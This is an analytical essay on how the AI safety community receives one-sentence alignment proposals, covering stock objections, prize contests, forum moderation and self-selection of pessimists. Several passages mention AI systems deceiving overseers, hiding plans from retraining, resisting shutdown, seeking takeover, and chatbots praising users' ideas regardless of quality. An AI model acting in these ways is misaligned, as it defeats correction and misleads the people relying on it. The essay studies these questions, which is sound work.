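# Why simple AI alignment proposals get little scrutiny within the safety community

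## What counts as a simple proposal, and the four explanations for its neglect

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. Researchers have worked on it since the 2000s and still disagree about how hard it is. Newcomers often propose a solution that fits in one sentence, and some complain that the AI safety community dismisses such solutions before anyone has examined or tested them.

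One simple proposal is to tell the AI to be good. This sounds plausible because chatbots already follow instructions in plain English and can discuss ethics at length, so they seem to have some grasp of what "good" means. Another is to build a tool that only answers questions, since a system that never acts seems unable to do damage. A third is to train the AI on well-chosen examples of good behaviour, because models learn so much else from examples.

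None of these ideas is silly or new to the field. *Aren't there easy solutions to AI alignment?*, an entry on AISafety.info, a question-and-answer site run by specialists and volunteers, lists eight ideas of this sort, each beginning "Why can't we just". They include switching the AI off when it misbehaves, not giving it a body, and using a more powerful AI to control a dangerous one. According to the site, these ideas are generally agreed to be flawed, incomplete or hard to implement. The dispute is about whether that agreement rests on anything more than general arguments.

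### What the words mean

The word "alignment" causes some of the trouble. AISafety.info's *AI's goals may not match ours* notes that people who apply it to present-day systems generally mean controlling observable behaviour, such as keeping a chatbot from producing slurs. Someone who thinks alignment is going well may have that in mind, while someone who disagrees is thinking about a system that can outwit its developers. *Why I expect successful (narrow) alignment* (Baumann, 2018) uses a modest definition, in which AI systems behave "broadly in line with what their human operators intend". This definition allows for the kind of bugs ordinary software has, and it does not require the operators' intentions to be good.

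A simple proposal is an alignment idea that someone can state in a sentence or two and that needs no new theory. It may still be expensive. Baumann gives a handy specimen: train a neural network to read a description of an outcome and predict how far the human operator would approve, then build a system that maximises the predicted approval. (Baumann offered this only as an illustration and did not recommend building it.)

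A one-sentence proposal is rarely specific enough to test, though. "Train it on good examples" doesn't specify which examples to use, when in training to use them, or what result would count as success. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and probably the field's best-known pessimist, complains that people with naive proposals never sketch what training they would do to align what output. Arbital's *Don't try to solve the entire alignment problem* asks for ideas crisp enough that a discussion can get beyond "does not / does too". That seems fair to ask of proposers, but a critic who rejects the one-sentence version has a similar problem, because the sentence covers many methods and the critic has usually pictured only one.

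The safety community consists of the researchers, funders and forum writers who work on severe risks from advanced AI, whether in laboratories, non-profits or universities. It includes both pessimists, who expect alignment to be very hard, and optimists, who expect it to be fairly easy. Baumann put the chance of successful narrow alignment at about 90%, or about 80% after allowing for the views of more worried people. Quintin Pope, who writes as an "alignment insider" in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, estimated the chance of doom at around 5%.

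### Simple is not the same as easy

"Simple" describes an idea, while "easy" describes the problem or the work of finding the idea that solves it. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* builds on a suggestion by Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, that alignment could fall anywhere from "very easy" to "impossible", and that research should deal with progressively harder cases. Even if alignment is near the hard end of that range, it could still have a simple solution. Baumann also distinguishes the claim that someone will solve alignment from the claim that alignment is easy, which people often conflate. Baumann defends only the first, partly because money and researchers will pour in once the problem looks serious, and partly because only one of many approaches has to work.

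Yudkowsky's own example of a simple idea that was hard to find is ReLU, max(x, 0). ReLU is an activation function, the formula an artificial neuron applies to its input before passing on the result. For decades most networks used a different one, the S-shaped sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Training sends a correction signal backwards through the layers, and each layer multiplies the signal by, among other things, the slope of the activation function. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4. Over ten layers, the slopes alone cut the signal to at most (1/4)^10, or about one millionth of its original size, so the early layers barely learn. ReLU's slope is 1 for every positive input, so for those inputs it doesn't shrink the signal.

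The field took decades to find, check and adopt ReLU, though a schoolchild could learn the formula in a minute. Yudkowsky thinks alignment is similar. He thinks that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing all the simple ideas that turned out to work, could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Without it, he expects researchers to be stuck with the equivalent of sigmoids, which ReLU largely replaced, on the first critical try, when a system is first so capable that nobody could correct an alignment failure afterwards. A pessimist can therefore favor simple solutions and still doubt that anyone has found the right one yet.

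The argument is about waiting times, and it is less decisive than it looks. Suppose an insight of this kind takes thirty years on average but is equally likely to turn up in any year. The chance of getting it within five years is about 15%, which is well worth having. If the solution needs two such insights, one after the other, the chance falls to about 1%, and nobody knows how many are missing. People who feel ignored can also take some comfort from the ReLU story, because anyone who had tried the formula early could have learned something useful with little effort.

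### Four levels of scrutiny

Scrutiny is attention that could change the verdict on a proposal, such as a specific objection, a worked counterexample or an experiment. "Nobody looked at my idea" can mean that the idea went unnoticed, drew no specific objection, was never tested or was never followed up.

A proposal can get noticed easily. On the forum LessWrong, the *Half-baked AI safety ideas thread* invited people to post unfinished ideas in separate comments so that readers could consider each one, and it drew 61 comments. The community therefore gives such ideas some room. Such attention does not amount to scrutiny, since a proposal can collect readers and upvotes without anyone saying what is wrong with it.

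A specific objection describes how a particular proposal would fail, which gives the proposer something to work with. In another LessWrong thread, *All AGI safety questions welcome (especially basic ones)*, participants discussed getting answers out of a powerful system that only makes predictions. One participant replied that to ask such a system a question, its users would have to forge the sense data it would receive if what they were asking about were true. The more complete the system's picture of the world, the harder the data would be to forge, and a mistake could produce useless or malign answers without anyone noticing. The same participant conceded that this might still be easier than the ordinary alignment problem.

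AISafety.info's *Could we tell the AI to do what's morally right?* is more mixed. It objects that people disagree about what is right, that a well-defined concept of rightness is difficult to encode, and that nobody knows how to make an AI pursue any particular goal safely and reliably. The last objection applies to any proposal for giving an AI a goal, simple or complicated, so it has little to do with morality. The objection about encoding does concern this proposal, and Baumann's answer to it was that a system with powerful enough learning algorithms could learn what humans approve of without anyone writing it down. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's posting of Baumann's essay replied that people learned to tell help from manipulation by dealing with other people, so their judgement may fail on an AI that behaves in unfamiliar ways. None of this scrutiny involved an experiment,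 and each step gave the other side something specific to answer.

Testing means building a version of the idea and measuring what happens. Follow-up means then changing the design, fixing the first fault or trying a larger model. Follow-up matters because most first versions work badly, and one poor result is weak evidence about other versions of the idea.

People can reject a proposal before testing it without being careless. In *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, Gillen describes once telling an audience that a small amount of fine-tuning (extra training on top of a finished language model) would leave the model close to a harmless simulator, and so probably safe. Gillen later dropped the view, without an experiment, on the ground that useful superhuman capability involves goal-directedness, which the earlier argument had left out. Gillen also blames the "ambient memes of the time" for the original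 mistake, which suggests that a simple and optimistic idea was fashionable in at least some circles and that the community does not always lean against such ideas.

Quick dismissal is rejecting a proposal on a general argument, without testing it or constructing a counterexample. A false rejection is throwing out a proposal that would have worked. Many quick dismissals may be correct. One common reason for failure on AISafety.info's list is that the idea might work eventually, but not on the first try.

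### The explanations and what they would predict

People who think simple proposals are neglected offer four explanations. The first is self-selection. Someone who expects alignment to be very hard has more reason to make a career of it than someone who expects the problem to resolve itself, which would make the group more pessimistic on average. Simple ideas would then be read by people who already believe that such ideas fail. The second is a habit from computer security. *AI safety mindset* applies it to AI because designers in both fields may face something intelligent that finds flaws they missed. People with this habit first ask how a design could fail and leave the burden of proof with the designer, so a general objection can be accepted as a complete review.

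The status explanation is that researchers win more admiration for difficult mathematics or an intricate research programme than for trying the obvious thing. If so, simple proposals would be neglected even by readers with no view on whether they work. The last explanation is that grant-makers and journals reward things such as novelty or a fit with an existing agenda. A plain test of an old idea offers little of either, especially if the result is negative.

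Of the four explanations, only the status account is directly about simplicity. A community of pessimists with a security mindset ought to reject complicated proposals too, and Arbital reports that "most proposals in alignment theory get shot down". It advises newcomers to start by criticising, since "proposal X is broken or incomplete" is usually a true premise. Showing that simple proposals are especially neglected would therefore require comparing their record of rejection with that of complicated ones. Outsiders also dismiss ideas quickly. Pope cites the economist Robin Hanson's observation that small groups with counterintuitive beliefs develop their own language, which outsiders seldom learn, so outsiders attack the general plausibility of the belief rather than the specific arguments for it.

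If simple proposals are neglected, there are two possible explanations. On the missed-routes reading, the community has rejected workable ideas, so some of those it rejected early should succeed when somebody later tries them. On the filtering reading, experienced people recognise familiar mistakes and save everyone's time, so the rejected ideas should fail when tested.

These predictions overlap more than they seem to. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a hundred simple proposals would work and that readers reject ninety-five of the hundred at random. They have a 95% chance of rejecting the one that works, and even if they do, ninety-four of their ninety-five rejections, or about 99%, are correct. To show that the filtering reflects skill, its defenders need evidence that the ideas the community accepted do better than the ones it rejected.

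The two sides also disagree about what success would look like. AISafety.info's list includes the objection that many safety methods work while an AI is relatively weak but break once it passes some level of capability. Someone who holds that view can accept a good result on today's models without changing their mind. That is coherent, but they can't yet claim credit for predicting failures that haven't happened. An early, specific prediction that a method would fail on existing models is a much better test of the filter.

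### What each kind of evidence can settle

Public records, such as forum threads and published replies, can show which level of scrutiny an idea reached, but they leave out private conversations and seldom reveal why a reader stayed silent. Surveys can show how opinion varies across the field, and theory can show how people joining and leaving would shift it. Neither can show whether the resulting opinion is wrong. May argues in *Why Smart People Make Weak Arguments* that finding motivated reasoning behind an intellectual's attack on AI does not refute the argument. Likewise, finding that pessimists were gloomy before they joined the field does not refute their arguments.

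Experiments on evaluators are better at establishing causes. If an experimenter gives comparable groups of readers simple and difficult-looking versions of the same work, any difference in their marks must come from the presentation or from chance. But alignment researchers might not react as the subjects did. Grant records show where money went, but unless funders publish the applications they refused, nobody can tell whether simple proposals fared better or worse than others.

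A case history can prove that the community wrongly rejected at least one idea, or that one much-mocked idea deserved rejection. It can't show how often such rejections are wrong, because people remember and retell the striking cases. Tests on models give the most direct evidence of whether the ideas work. They can settle the question for particular models and measurements, but not whether a method would hold on the first critical try, where the pessimists expect it to fail.

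## The public record: how simple proposals are received

Much of the argument about simple proposals has taken place on public question-and-answer pages, forums and contest pages, so anyone can check how far particular ideas got.

### Stock answers

The most common proposals already have answers. AISafety.info lists "Why can't we just" questions, then gives five common reasons why alignment proposals fail. These reasons are general, so a critic still has to show how one applies to a particular proposal.

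| Reason for failure | What a critic must add to make it specific |
|---|---|
| The proposal needs human observers who are smarter than the AI | A judgement that people would get wrong, and what the AI could do with the mistake |
| It makes sense in ordinary language but is too unclear to use | Two readings of the instruction that lead to different behaviour |
| It solves only part of the problem | The part it leaves out |
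| It works only in situations like those in training | A situation in which the behaviour would change |
| It might work eventually, but not on the first try | A fault that would appear only in a system too capable to correct |

AISafety.info's list leaves readers to match reasons to proposals themselves. Some matches are easy. Denying the AI a body doesn't stop it from acting over a network connection or by persuading people, and a critic can point this out in one sentence. "Not on the first try" is a specific objection to solving alignment by trial and error, which depends on having many tries. But it is only a general objection to telling the AI to be friendly, and it applies just as well to the most elaborate research programme in the field.

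The reason about training situations is the most useful of the five because researchers can test it on an existing model. They can train the model on one kind of input and check whether its good behaviour persists when they switch to another. The list doesn't include results from any such test.

A sixth reason people sometimes give is that if the solution were simple, someone would have found it by now. This argument doesn't address any particular proposal, and the history of ReLU is a fair counterexample.

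A newcomer with a common idea can find an answer in about a minute, so it would be wrong to call any of this neglect.

But a stock answer covers a whole group of similar proposals, so someone with an unusual one may correctly feel that nobody has looked at it.

### Replies from prominent researchers

Established researchers get general objections too. In 2022 Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reviewed a range of other people's research proposals to explain why a problem he calls the "sharp left turn" seemed neglected. On this view, a system's capabilities at some point start to generalise very widely, but its alignment does not generalise equally well, and many of its earlier alignment properties break. Soares also mentioned some proposals that seemed promising.

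A reviewer who asks whether each plan deals with the same difficulty has to understand the plan well enough to answer, so the review can produce a specific objection. But the difficulty here, the sharp left turn, is a forecast. A researcher who doubts that it will happen learns little from hearing that a plan doesn't survive it, and in 2022 nobody could settle the matter by running the plan on a model.

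These plans were complex and came from working researchers, but that did not protect them from this kind of criticism. Soares also complained of neglect, but he thought the field was overlooking the hardest part of the problem, whereas people with simple proposals think it overlooks easy solutions.

The essay "AI is easy to control", by Pope and Nora Belrose, is a better test of how the community treats optimists, because its title states the view that pessimists are supposed to dismiss. It drew written replies, including *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, which separates whether an easy technical solution exists from whether people would use it. In one section, the reply assumes the easy solution exists and argues that a catastrophic takeover would still be likely, because somebody could build an AI that wants some outcome as badly as a person might want to get out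 of debt, and that makes plans and invents things to achieve it. Such an AI would be dangerous if that desire were stronger than its habits of obedience and norm-following.

This is a substantive argument that could change a reader's mind. But it is about what people will choose to build, and it would hold even if every technical claim in the essay were true. Someone proposing a training method can do little to answer it, except perhaps make the method so cheap that nobody has a reason to skip it.

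In an exchange under *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, a commenter argued that rewiring an AI's neural circuits would not remove a bad plan, because the AI could keep copies of it in various places, and a sufficiently intelligent one had presumably done so already. The post's author disagreed, replying that developers do not program these systems line by line, that the systems can't really rewrite their own source code, and that hiding a plan internally would take something like gradient hacking, in which a model manipulates its own training. Yet the same author expected alignment generally not to survive increases in capability. If the community accepted any objection to simple proposals, you would not expect someone with this fairly pessimistic outlook to reject a bad argument for pessimism.

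Neither argument rests on an experiment, but both go well beyond "this is naive" and gave Pope and Belrose something definite to answer. It probably helped that Pope was already known in the field. An anonymous newcomer with the same thesis might have struggled to get one reply of that length.

### Contests that paid for solutions

Contests are the best public evidence on how the field treats ideas from strangers, because the organisers have promised to read the entries. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, offered prizes for ways of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting a model to answer straightforward questions honestly, even when people can't check the answer. The obvious approach is to train the model on questions that people can check, but it might learn to say what a person would believe, which scores as well as honesty whenever the person is right.

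The organisers judged entries in a way that came close to this report's definition of scrutiny. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, if several people sent in similar ideas, the organisers might post a description of the idea and a counterexample. New entries then had to address that counterexample and all earlier ones to be eligible for a prize. Entrants unsure whether they were on the right track could email a basic outline.

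This system saves the organisers from refuting the same idea repeatedly and lets later entrants see exactly what to fix. But it depends on someone deciding that a new idea is really the same as an old one. In the LessWrong comments on *Prizes for ELK proposals*, one entrant described submitting a couple of "hand-wavy" outlines, which the organisers thought the existing counterexamples broadly covered. One outline proposed forcing the model's concepts to stay compatible with people's. The entrant then posted the outlines publicly and asked why they didn't qualify. The organisers may well have been right, but they had only matched the outlines to a known category, and the entrant couldn't tell from that which step had failed.

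The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the organisers evaluated 30 distinct proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them. By the end of the contest, they had received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. About 16% of proposals won a prize, and 28% won either a prize or an honourable mention. These rates are hard to reconcile with the idea that reviewers reject everything.

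However, a prize did not mean that a proposal worked. The contest paid for proposed algorithms, and an entry could win without anyone running it. No winning entry solved the problem, and the Alignment Research Center evidently kept looking for a solution by a complex route. It later published a paper on formalising the presumption of independence, an open theoretical problem that it described as central to its approach to ELK.

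The AI Alignment Awards followed, with results in 2023. *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* offered up to $100,000 for progress on two problems and let anyone take part. One was goal misgeneralisation, where an AI keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. For example, an agent that learns to collect a coin at the right-hand end of every level may keep running skilfully to the right after the coin is moved. The other was shutdown, a more careful version of a question on AISafety.info's list about why we can't just turn the AI off if it misbehaves. Here the field took a simple proposal seriously enough to offer outsiders money to make it work.

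*Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* reports 118 submissions. Seven won final prizes of $5,000 to $16,000, and five won honourable mentions of $1,000. The announcement includes judges' comments on the seven winning entries, but a reader trying to find out whether the judges rejected good ideas would need their reasons for the other decisions. The ELK organisers' counterexamples are much more useful for that purpose.

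An older contest, the AI Alignment Prize, ran from 2017 to 2019. According to LessWrong, its four rounds drew 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries, and 6, 5, 2 and 4 people won awards. The organisers named two bottlenecks, a lack of prestige and the time the contest took them. The lack of prestige loosely fits the status explanation, but it affected the whole contest, not simple entries in particular.

These figures don't separate simple entries from complicated ones, so they can't show that simple ideas did worse. The entrants were also unusual because they had read a technical brief and tried to answer it, which most people with a one-sentence proposal never do.

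### Getting past the moderators

A newcomer who doesn't enter a contest will probably end up on a forum such as LessWrong. According to LessWrong's *[New] Rejected Content Section*, a moderator reviews each new user's first post or comment before it goes live. Since 2023 the site's team has published what it rejects, usually with a reason, partly so outsiders can look for good submissions it turned down by mistake.

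LessWrong's team tightened its standards because of an influx of users who, according to *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, seemed to have come to discuss AI rather than because they shared the site's standards of argument. The standard reasons for rejection include "Low Quality or 101-Level AI Content" and ignoring relevant earlier discussion. Moderators look for good reasoning, a new and interesting point, new evidence or some advance on earlier discussion.

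A simple proposal that restates an old idea without new evidence can fail these tests and never appear on the site, even if the idea is right, because the moderators judge what a post adds, not whether the proposal would work. Its author would do better to ask why the idea wouldn't work. LessWrong recommends its open threads for introductory questions, including whether an idea for a post would be well received. The *AGI Safety FAQ / all-dumb-questions-allowed thread* was explicitly open to extremely basic questions, including from people who hadn't read anything or looked for the answer first.

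Then chatbots made it easy to produce long essays. In 2025 LessWrong adopted a policy on machine-written text that required established users to add significant value and vouch for everything they posted. A later note bars first-time writers from using any AI text in their submissions. In the comments, a member of the team said there were four or five machine-written posts a day and that they were evidently much worse than the others. Another moderator commented that they were trying to spend "a few minutes" on each new user and found cues from writing style very helpful.

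The best counts come from *Raemon's Shortform*, where Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, wrote in about July 2025 that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting accounts of an emergent, recursive process they had discovered while talking to a chatbot. A colleague's table put the figure lower, at about eight a day, up from an earlier average of less than one. But the moderators' morning queue usually held around 30 users, and often nearer 60. Raemon's impression was that they rejected more than half of these, and probably more than three quarters, as machine-written slop. A commenter who spent twenty minutes asking chatbots where to post such material found that they all suggested LessWrong.

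These are a moderator's impressions and one rough table, neither of which separates alignment proposals from everything else. A page of LessWrong's *Moderation Log* from about the same time gives some idea of the mixture. Of ten rejected posts, the moderators turned down seven for relying on machine-written text and one because it was "Not obviously not Language Model". They marked the other two as difficult to evaluate, with potential yellow flags. None of the ten stated reasons explained what was wrong with the idea.

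The rejected posts include a theory of three-dimensional time, a manifesto for a new economy and an argument that consciousness may be fundamental to reality. Judging by their openings, only one of the ten is clearly about alignment. It presents a framework called LENS-AI as a "new paradigm" for evaluating AI reasoning, so it is hardly a simple proposal. Ten posts are too few to estimate how many rejected posts are about alignment. Even if they were a random sample, the true share could be anything from under 1% to about 45%. But they are enough to show that a raw count of rejections is poor evidence that moderators suppress simple ideas, because much of what they reject is elaborate.

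*So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* describes users who work with a chatbot and arrive at a new framework for alignment, "often involving evolution or recursion", which the chatbot praises whatever its quality. It was written in response to Raemon's request for something to send these users. Experienced readers have read dozens of worthless papers of this kind, so they stop as soon as they recognise the style. The author concedes that a particular idea may still be good, and advises writing it without a chatbot, simplifying it to a few sentences and trying it on other people.

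Filtering by style can disadvantage people who need help with their English. Under the 2025 policy, a non-native speaker complained that they needed a chatbot to check grammar and technical terms, though the ideas were entirely their own. A moderator replied that the team makes no exceptions, because investigating each person's reasons would take too long. Raemon said more bluntly in the same discussion that machine-written text has to be reliably true, not just true, without taking up much of the moderators' attention. This is a reasonable way to run a website, but it makes a rejection notice very weak evidence about whether the idea was any good.

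In 2026 LessWrong began to allow machine-written text inside labelled blocks. At the same time, it extended automatic rejection to established users whose posts score above a threshold on its detector, and said it would lower the threshold. It did not change its standards for newcomers, and is unlikely to accept a first post made up mostly of labelled blocks.

Filtering has also become harder. About eight months after the original post, Raemon reported fewer submissions about awakened chatbots and more from people who had spent months running machine-learning experiments with a chatbot's help. These sounded plausible at a glance but usually didn't explain why the experiment should be interesting, and the moderators disagreed about whether a couple of them were legitimate. On the missed-routes reading, this is the most worrying part of the record, because a submission from a newcomer who had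 really tested a simple idea would now look much like the others in the queue.

The Effective Altruism Forum has a similar problem. In *Wholly AI-generated posts should not be allowed on the EA Forum*, a daily reader estimates that perhaps 15 to 20 posts appear each day, most with long and vague titles. The reader wants to give genuine newcomers a chance, but has found that a long, complicated post from a new user with no upvotes is usually machine-written. Under the forum's rules, if someone generates a bad post from bullet points and doesn't edit it, moderators would move it to the author's personal blog, where fewer people will see it.

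*Issue with AI alignment* gives the perspective of a newcomer whom LessWrong had rejected. The writer had wanted feedback above all, so posting on a personal blog would have defeated the purpose. They were willing to be told they were a "nut job" if someone explained why in terms they could follow. They also wondered how many other people had been treated the same way. Going by Raemon's figures, LessWrong probably rejects hundreds of people a month, few of whom will have received the explanation they wanted.

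### How ideas travel through the community

Moderators and contest judges matter more in AI safety than in most sciences, because much of the field developed outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, and in doing so left behind academia's drawbacks and perhaps some of its strengths.

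*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) studies this ecosystem as an epistemic culture, meaning the shared habits and institutions through which a group produces knowledge and decides what to believe. It traces the origins of effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety itself, three ideas that brought several communities together. It then examines how such ideas develop and spread through online community-building (including forums and careers advice), AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

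Forums and prizes are central institutions of the field, and a proposal that fails in both has missed two of its four main routes to an audience. Careers advisers also influence which problems newcomers think are worth working on, and this may determine whether a simple idea gets attention even before anyone has written it down.

The study provides only limited evidence about dismissal. Ahmed and colleagues aim to describe one community in detail, and they deliberately don't explore parallel ones in depth, such as the people who work on the present-day harms of AI. A description of how ideas spread within a group can show where some might be filtered out, but finding out whether that filtering is unusually harsh would require a comparison with other fields.

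### Plenty of objections, few tests

Well-known simple proposals do get attention. Critics have stock answers to them, and shutdown had its own prize contest. The claim that nobody looks at simple proposals is much closer to the truth for a newcomer's post, which may get a few minutes of a moderator's time and a standard reason for rejection. Proposals between these extremes usually get a written objection, of varying quality, with no test to support it. No critic in the exchanges described here built the proposal and measured what happened.

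The record offers little evidence that simplicity itself counts against a proposal. Soares applied a general objection to the plans of professionals, the contests didn't sort their entries by complexity, and LessWrong's moderators spend much of their time turning away grand frameworks. LessWrong's rejected posts are public, so a few readers could get better evidence by drawing a large random sample, picking out the alignment proposals, and comparing the reasons given for rejecting simple and complicated ones.

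Even that would miss whatever happens in private. The ELK organisers invited entrants to email them, and the exchange over the two hand-wavy outlines is public only because the entrant chose to post it. The largest gap is probably inside AI laboratories, where a researcher with access to a model can try a simple method quickly and may never publish the result if it fails. Some proposals that seem untested may have been tested there.

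## Theory and surveys: do pessimists select themselves into the field?

If most readers of a safety forum already expected alignment to be very hard before they joined the field, a simple proposal faces an unsympathetic audience there, however well its author argues for it. There are good theoretical reasons to expect something like this. Forum threads don't show what readers believed before they joined, and surveys are less help than theory because they usually question people after they have joined.

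### How an argument collects believers

The economist Philip Trammell described the basic mechanism in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*. Someone hears an unusual claim, such as that AI safety research is the best possible use of charitable money, and listens to a first round of arguments. How convincing these seem depends on their real strength plus some random error. Listeners who aren't convinced leave, and the rest raise their remaining objections and hear a second round. After a few rounds, most people who know the deeper arguments believe the claim, because hardly anyone else stayed to hear them.

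Long chains of plausible steps make this worse. Suppose a case has five steps, and each listener has an independent 80% chance of accepting each one. Only 33% would accept the whole case. But 80% of those who reach the fifth step accept it, so the case looks strong to anyone who consults only the well informed. Each sceptic also looks a bit foolish, since four people in five accept the step that sceptic rejected.

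The best case against the claim may therefore never get written. An engineer who decides after one evening that AI risk is nonsense is unlikely to spend ten years arguing that professionally. If pressed for a reason, they will probably give a poor one that believers answered long ago. That tells you little about how good their argument would be if they had worked on it for years, as believers have.

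People also leave for sensible reasons. In *Why I expect successful (narrow) alignment*, Tobias Baumann puts the chance of successful narrow alignment at about 90% and asks what other people should work on if that is right. If AI systems will probably do what their operators intend, what the operators want matters more. Baumann therefore gives more weight to moral advocacy, AI policy and global coordination, as well as to less standard parts of AI safety. Baumann's priority is preventing suffering on a huge scale, and he advises people who share it to assume that narrow alignment will succeed.

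An optimist who takes this advice may write one essay on why alignment will probably work and then spend a career on something else, while a pessimist has good reason to keep writing about why it will probably fail. However, Baumann accepts that it can make sense to work on alignment as a precaution, and a 10% chance of failure is enough to worry about, so optimists also have a reason to stay.

### Bad luck, bias and bad critics

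A commenter on Trammell's argument raised a good objection. If believers are just people who happened to say yes five times, one more sound objection should change the minds of a fifth of them. Arguments with committed minorities don't usually go like that. The commenter thought it more likely that most people who hold mistaken minority views reach them through systematic bias, and only a few through unlucky reasoning.

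The self-selection explanation depends on people with a lasting tendency to find gloomy arguments convincing, because they will bring that tendency to every proposal they read. Someone who became a pessimist through a run of bad luck should judge the next proposal about as fairly as anyone else.

Another commenter had worried that clever arguments about AI risk might convince them of something false. Over about four years they became more confident, partly because many of the critics they read didn't seem to understand the main points. That is weak evidence. *The main way I've seen people turn ideologically crazy* points out that most critics of any idea argue badly whether or not the idea is right. If 90% of critics argue badly against true ideas and 85% against false ones, meeting a bad critic should raise an undecided person's confidence in the idea from 50% to about 51%. Likewise, people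 with simple proposals can't infer much from someone dismissing their idea with a silly argument.

Outsiders still have reason to consider the pessimists' arguments, since selection of some kind affects which claims people hear on almost any subject. The usual remedy is to spend a little longer looking for the other side, then judge the arguments on their merits. That works well when both sides have had energetic advocates for years, but searching can't turn up arguments that nobody has written down.

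For alignment in general, this problem has become less serious. Pope and Belrose have argued publicly and at length for optimism, and people who disagree have replied. But the case for a particular training method could still be missing. Fortunately, people can check whether a training method works on current models by trying it, which they can't do for most claims about the distant future.

### A small model of who joins

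Suppose everyone who has thought about alignment rates its difficulty from 0 (trivial) to 100 (practically impossible). Suppose also that the ratings follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, so about two-thirds of people fall between 30 and 70. Finally, suppose only people who gave a rating above 70 join the field.

The cut-off is one standard deviation above the mean, so about 16% of people join. Dividing the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off (0.242) by the share of people beyond it (0.159) gives 1.525, the joiners' average distance above the mean in standard deviations. Their average score is therefore 50 + 20 × 1.525, or about 80.

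The same method works for other rules about who joins or stays.

| Who ends up in the field | Share of everyone | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 50 |
| Only people above 70 | 16% | 80 |
| People above 70, except that those above 90 leave as hopeless | 14% | 78 |
| Only people between 50 and 70 | 34% | 59 |
| Anyone, but the chance of joining doubles with every 20 points | Depends on the starting chance | 64 |

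The most hopeless joiners, about one in seven, leave the field. Their departure lowers the average by less than three points, because most joiners were never that extreme.

The last rule is probably the most realistic, since the field contains optimists. It shifts the average opinion by 14 points without changing the spread. About a quarter of the field would still think alignment is easier than the average outsider does, whereas a strict cut-off at 70 would exclude all such people.

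None of these calculations uses the true difficulty of alignment. The same people would join the field whether the true score was 50 or 80. Their average of 80 would be far too pessimistic in the first case and correct in the second, where everyone else would be complacent. Showing that pessimists selected themselves into the field therefore would not show that they are wrong.

Even the direction of the selection is uncertain. Two people might spend the same few weeks thinking about alignment. One decides that it is hopeless, takes another job and stops thinking about it. The other decides that it is difficult but doable, becomes a researcher and thinks about it for another ten years. The second person's opinion ends up much better informed, but they kept working on the problem partly because their first impression was encouraging. Their career also gives them a reason to keep believing that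 the problem is solvable. This kind of selection would make the field more hopeful than the whole group of people who once took the problem seriously, as in the table's 50-to-70 rule compared with the rule above 70.

You can't simply defer to whoever has thought about the problem longest. *Seth Herd's Shortform* reports that long-standing researchers such as Rohin Shah and Paul Christiano tend to be more worried than newer optimists, who think more about current neural networks, but much less worried than the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Perhaps people worry more as they gain experience, but only up to a point. Or perhaps people who entered the field in different years heard different arguments.

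According to Herd, the institute's leaders put the chance of doom above 90% and are trying to stop research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. They have stayed, although the model assumes that hopeless people leave. Someone can give up on a technical solution and remain an influential reader of other people's proposals.

### The opposite pressure inside AI companies

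Safety researchers at AI companies may go through a further round of selection that favours optimists. Those who believe their employer is heading for disaster have a strong reason to quit that colleagues who think the risks are under control don't have.

As a rough illustration, if a company's staff are the people above 70 in the model and everyone above 80 resigns, about 42% of them leave. Those who stay average about 75 and those who leave average about 89, a gap of 14 points that appears without anyone changing their mind. If the former staff then do most of the public talking, outsiders will overestimate how gloomy the profession is.

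This matters for simple proposals because company researchers have the best access to powerful models. If optimists are over-represented at companies, simple methods may be received most favorably where they are also easiest to test.

I wouldn't put much weight on the numbers, though.

Worried people sometimes stay in the hope of influencing the company, and people resign for many reasons besides fear. To measure the effect, someone would have to ask staff for their risk estimates and then record who left.

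### What AI researchers in general believe

The largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), gives a baseline because it mostly covers people who work outside AI safety. It went to researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2022. It reached 18,459 working email addresses in October 2023 and received 2,778 responses (15%).

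Before answering the questions on alignment, respondents read a summary of computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI would carry out a request to the letter, even if the result was not what the person had in mind. They then rated how hard this problem was compared with other problems in AI. Some 36% said "harder" and 21% said "much harder". A majority also called it a very important problem or among the most important in the field. But respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems.

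This counts against the simplest version of the self-selection explanation. If 57% of AI researchers think alignment is harder than other problems in their field, that belief can't be what distinguishes the few who work on it. Joining probably depends more on whether someone thinks the problem is urgent and worth their time. The question was also about relative difficulty, so a respondent could answer "harder" and still expect researchers to solve alignment comfortably.

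People who had thought more about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines were somewhat more worried. Those who had given the subject "a lot" or "a great deal" of thought put the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad at a median of 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about it. Grace and colleagues point out that thinking about a topic may improve people's predictions, but that people may also think about it because they are already concerned.

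One table in the paper shows a much larger gap, with 71% of the heavy thinkers putting more than a 10% chance on an extremely bad outcome, against 34% of the others. The 71% can't be right, because another table gives the heavy thinkers' median for the same outcome as 5%, and at most half of a group can be above its median. The most likely explanation is that someone swapped two entries in the heavy thinkers' column. Swapping them back gives 41% against 34%, which fits the paper's overall figure of 38% for people who gave at least a 10% chance. The 71% is therefore probably a typing error, which makes it weak evidence that studying the subject makes people pessimistic or that pessimists are more likely to study it.

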